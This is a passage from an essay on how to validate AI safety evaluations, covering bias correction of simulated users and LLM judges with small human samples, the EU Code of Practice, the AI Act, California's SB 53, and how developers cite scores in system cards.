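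Medical records come closer to measuring the outcome, because a clinician has examined the person. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. But clinicians record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient mentions it, and the notes do not show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Researchers could get a better idea of this by comparing these patients with similar ones who had used chatbots less, or by checking whether relapses became more common after a change to a popular model.

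## Correcting proxy scores with human data, and what rules require

Experiments on people and records of real use are usually too slow or too scarce to replace simulations and LLM judges, but a small amount of human data can correct the results of these substitutes. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Hullman, Broska and colleagues, compares such correction with the more common approach of showing that a simulation resembles people and then using its results unchanged.

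### Why resemblance is not enough

The common approach is to run some experiments on both people and simulated participants. If the results look alike, researchers use the simulation for related experiments that nobody has run on people. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and accept it for exploratory work, such as choosing which hypotheses to test, but not for confirming that an effect exists.

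The earlier experiments may be in the language model's training data. If so, its success on them overstates how well it would do on a new one. Developers of the largest commercial models, which are often the best simulators, seldom publish their training data. Researchers can avoid the problem by defining a fixed set of scenarios, testing a random sample of them on people and generalising only to the rest of the set. For example, an evaluator with 2,000 combinations of persona and topic could test a random 100 on people and estimate the simulator's accuracy on the other 1,900, but the estimate would not apply to a new product.

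Small errors can also distort an estimated effect if they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose a simulator overstates the share of users who adopt a false belief by two points when the chatbot flatters them and understates it by two points when the chatbot is neutral. Its average error is zero, but it overstates the effect of flattery by four points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

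To rule out such errors, researchers would have to know how the simulator's mistakes vary between conditions, which they can learn only from the human results the simulation was supposed to replace. This is a strong reason not to treat a simulated effect as established. It does not show that simulated effects are usually wrong, and a developer with no human data may still do better with a simulated ranking than with none. But small simulated differences deserve little trust. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

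### Adding the human-simulated gap

The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses paired data (a human result and a simulated result for the same case) to estimate the simulator's error and remove it. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey statisticians, who have long combined a small sample of people with cheaper predictions about everyone else. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its simplest form:

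corrected estimate = average simulated result on N cases + average (human − simulated) gap on n paired cases.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many users would adopt a false belief after talking with a chatbot. A simulation of 10,000 users gives 12%. The evaluator then recruits 400 people at random from the same population, lets them talk with the chatbot, and simulates each of them as well. Of these 400 people, 20% adopt the belief, compared with 13% of their simulated counterparts. The corrected estimate is

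12% + (20% − 13%) = 19%.

Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 12% with a 95% interval of about 11.4% to 12.6%, which looks precise but is far too low. The corrected result is 19%, one point below the 20% found in people. The simulation gave 13% for the recruits and 12% for the larger group, which suggests that the recruits were slightly more susceptible than average.

The paired data measure the total error from user drift and every other cause, so the evaluator does not need to know why the simulator is wrong. Negative controls can reveal that drift has occurred, but they do not measure this total.

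### How much the simulation adds

The correction removes bias, but it does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. If the simulated outcomes in the example have a correlation of 0.3 with the same people's real outcomes, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points by Chen and colleagues' formulas. Data from the 400 people alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the simulation. The simple correction improves precision here only if the correlation is above about 0.43.

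A newer version avoids this problem by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on N cases − simulated average on the n paired cases).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulation. The best weight in the example is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 19.7% with a standard error of 1.9 points.

When the evaluator uses the best weight and has far more simulated than human cases, the variance falls by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the number of human participants needed by about 9%. The table applies the formula to 400 people and 10,000 simulated cases.

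| Correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Reduction in variance | Number of people who would give the same precision without a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 438 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 527 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 756 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 1,809 |

The gains so far have been near the top of this table. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 real decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study used 100 human responses to correct simulations of two large surveys, and the gain was at most 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which limits how well any simulator can predict them.

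Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using the human data alone. With a correlation of 0.3, they probably would, unless each participant is very expensive. The paired data would then be useful to a safety team mainly for showing how wrong its simulation is.

### Matching the outcome, the population and the product

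A correction is valid only for the outcome and population in the paired data. For example, data on choices between fictitious supplements cannot correct a simulation of patients deciding whether to stop a prescribed medicine.

The correction also has to come from the right version of the product. Suppose the developer in the example updates the chatbot, simulates 10,000 users again and gets 15% instead of 12%. Adding the old gap of 7 points gives 22%, compared with 19% for the original chatbot. The correction adds 7 points to both results, so the difference between them is still the 3 points the simulator predicted. To correct the estimated effect of the update, the developer needs human data on both versions.

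These conditions are hard to meet for severe harms. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion, a sample of 400 people would contain no cases about 96% of the time. With no cases, the correction would reduce a simulator's prediction of 2% to about zero, and a new model that doubled the real rate would give the same result. Larger samples would make rare harms easier to detect, but would not remove the ethical limits on such experiments.

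Some methods relax the requirement that the paired sample represent the population. Hullman and colleagues describe one that combines a model of who took part with a model of how people respond, and remains valid if either model is correct. This could help an evaluator who can recruit only crowd workers. It is unlikely to help if nobody in the sample resembles the people at risk, because there would be no relevant responses to weight more heavily.

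### Checking an LLM judge against people

Correcting an LLM judge is much easier, because people can rate a chatbot's replies without exposing anyone to harm. Researchers usually compare the judge with human raters on a small sample, report high agreement and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce false findings even when agreement is high.

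In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference where none existed was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

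A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo constructed data in which one version of an AI tool wrote plainer feedback that was 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge gave longer text higher scores. Although the judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, it scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower. After a correction based on 15 human ratings per version, the plainer version was ahead by 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). A safety judge that gave long, polite refusals higher scores could similarly mislead a developer whose new model refused more briefly.

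The human ratings have to meet certain conditions. Evaluators must choose the replies at random, and they must not use the same replies to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human ratings, n the number of human ratings and N the total number of replies, the human ratings are worth about

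n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)).

With 50 human ratings of 1,000 replies and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 81. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge with one below 0.2. The judge in SIM-VAIL, the test with 30 simulated vulnerable users, had a correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors' ratings, or a ρ² of 0.24. By this standard, it would add little to ratings from one doctor per reply, though it would probably add more to the average rating of several doctors.

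Random sampling is inefficient when unsafe replies are rare. Some correction methods let evaluators oversample suspicious replies, as long as they know each reply's chance of selection. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 100,000 replies. Human raters check all 200 and find that 120 are unsafe. They also check 1,000 of the other 99,800 replies and find one that is unsafe. That one reply represents about 100 unsafe replies, so the estimated total is about 220. But the 95% interval runs from about 120 to 675, because the estimate of what the judge missed is based on a single unsafe reply. An evaluator who checked only the flagged replies would not have known about this uncertainty.

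Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that evaluators should repeat such checks as models change, because a judge validated on blunt refusals may wrongly score newer models' long explanations or partial answers. They recommend comparing judges' scores with people's on current replies, separately for each category of harm, and testing whether long replies or refusals with explanations make the judges less accurate. A judge could agree with people about fraud but not about privacy, and a single average would hide the difference.

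They also recommend publishing the whole scorer, including the judge's version and settings and the rule for combining scores, because changing the scorer can shift the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts does. Developers should also list the other scorers they considered, which would make it harder to pick the one with the most favorable result. Arawjo's checklist also includes how the evaluators recruited the raters, how much the raters agreed, and the corrected result with its interval.

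A corrected judge score still only estimates what human raters would have said. If the raters undervalue psychological harm, as the public raters in *PluriHarms* may have done, the corrected score will have the same bias.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official requirements on the validity of AI evaluations. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and requires companies that sign it to ensure that their main evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

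Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test. The chapter suggests showing it with large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and power, controls for confounding variables, and measures of agreement between human annotators. External validity means results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company might show this by documenting how the test differs from real use.

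These are examples of evidence, and the chapter sets no minimum sample size, level of agreement or correlation with human results. A company could describe in detail how its simulated users differ from real ones without measuring how much the difference matters. The definition of external validity also covers only what the model does, not what happens to users. A test that accurately predicted how often a chatbot endorses delusions would meet that definition whether or not those replies harmed anyone.

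Other parts of the chapter address harm more directly. Companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and the chapter suggests sources of information that include surveys and interviews about a model's effects on vulnerable groups. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. The chapter does not rank these methods or explain when a company should prefer one to another.

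Companies must tell the EU's AI Office how they scored each relevant evaluation and provide at least five random examples of its inputs and outputs. Five examples are too few to check a judge, but the AI Office can ask for more and could have its own experts rate them. Companies must also update their reports if new developments seriously undermine an evaluation's external validity. A study showing that a company's simulated users react very differently from people could arguably trigger this duty. Quicker tests during development, such as automated ones, do not have to meet the validity standards. This seems reasonable as long as companies do not later use them to justify a release.

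The code's scope is a more serious limit. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Public mental health appears only among the examples that companies consider when they look for further risks, so a company might never apply these standards to a test of whether its chatbot worsens delusions.

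Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The AI Act, SB 53 and technical guidelines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and to assess systemic risks, but it does not define a valid evaluation. Article 5, which bans harmful manipulative techniques, does not require any tests or specify whether a simulation or a benchmark could show that harm was likely. Regulators and courts would have to decide how much weight to give such evidence.

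California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the standard of evidence. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed many users in separate conversations would probably fall outside that definition.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that rules of this kind leave developers free to choose the prompts, scorers and thresholds behind their safety claims. They suggest that standards bodies set minimum expectations, including calibrated judges, a record of each version of a test, and claims no broader than the evidence. They do not want regulators to impose a single benchmark or judge. Minimum expectations seem better than a benchmark named in law, because models soon saturate benchmarks and developers could train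 for a compulsory test.

Technical guidelines are beginning to fill the gap, though mostly in general terms. Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce LLM judges' errors, but do not specify which statistical methods to use. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers benchmarks and human uplift studies. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026) covers automated evaluations, but mainly those that measure what models can do.

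### What developers conclude from the scores

Developers present much of this evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that these cards routinely cite benchmark results to show that a model is robust to harmful requests. That claim is about the model's replies, and a benchmark with a sound scorer can support it for the kinds of requests the benchmark contains.

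OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant uses both static prompts and simulated users, which can support different claims. The challenging prompts can show whether the model produces disallowed content more or less often than an earlier model given the same prompts. The adversarial simulations can show whether the model keeps replying safely when a simulated user presses it in a mental-health conversation. Neither test measures how often the model replies unsafely in ordinary use or how those replies would affect a person.

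A high score on the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that include a simulated laboratory workflow is evidence that the model knows how to do the work, which is a good reason for precautions when the possible harm is very severe. The score does not show how much the model would help a novice, since the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained much less from AI than experts had predicted. OpenAI could estimate the gap between the new model's score and how much it helps novices by giving a random sample of the harmless tasks from these tests to novices with and without AI.
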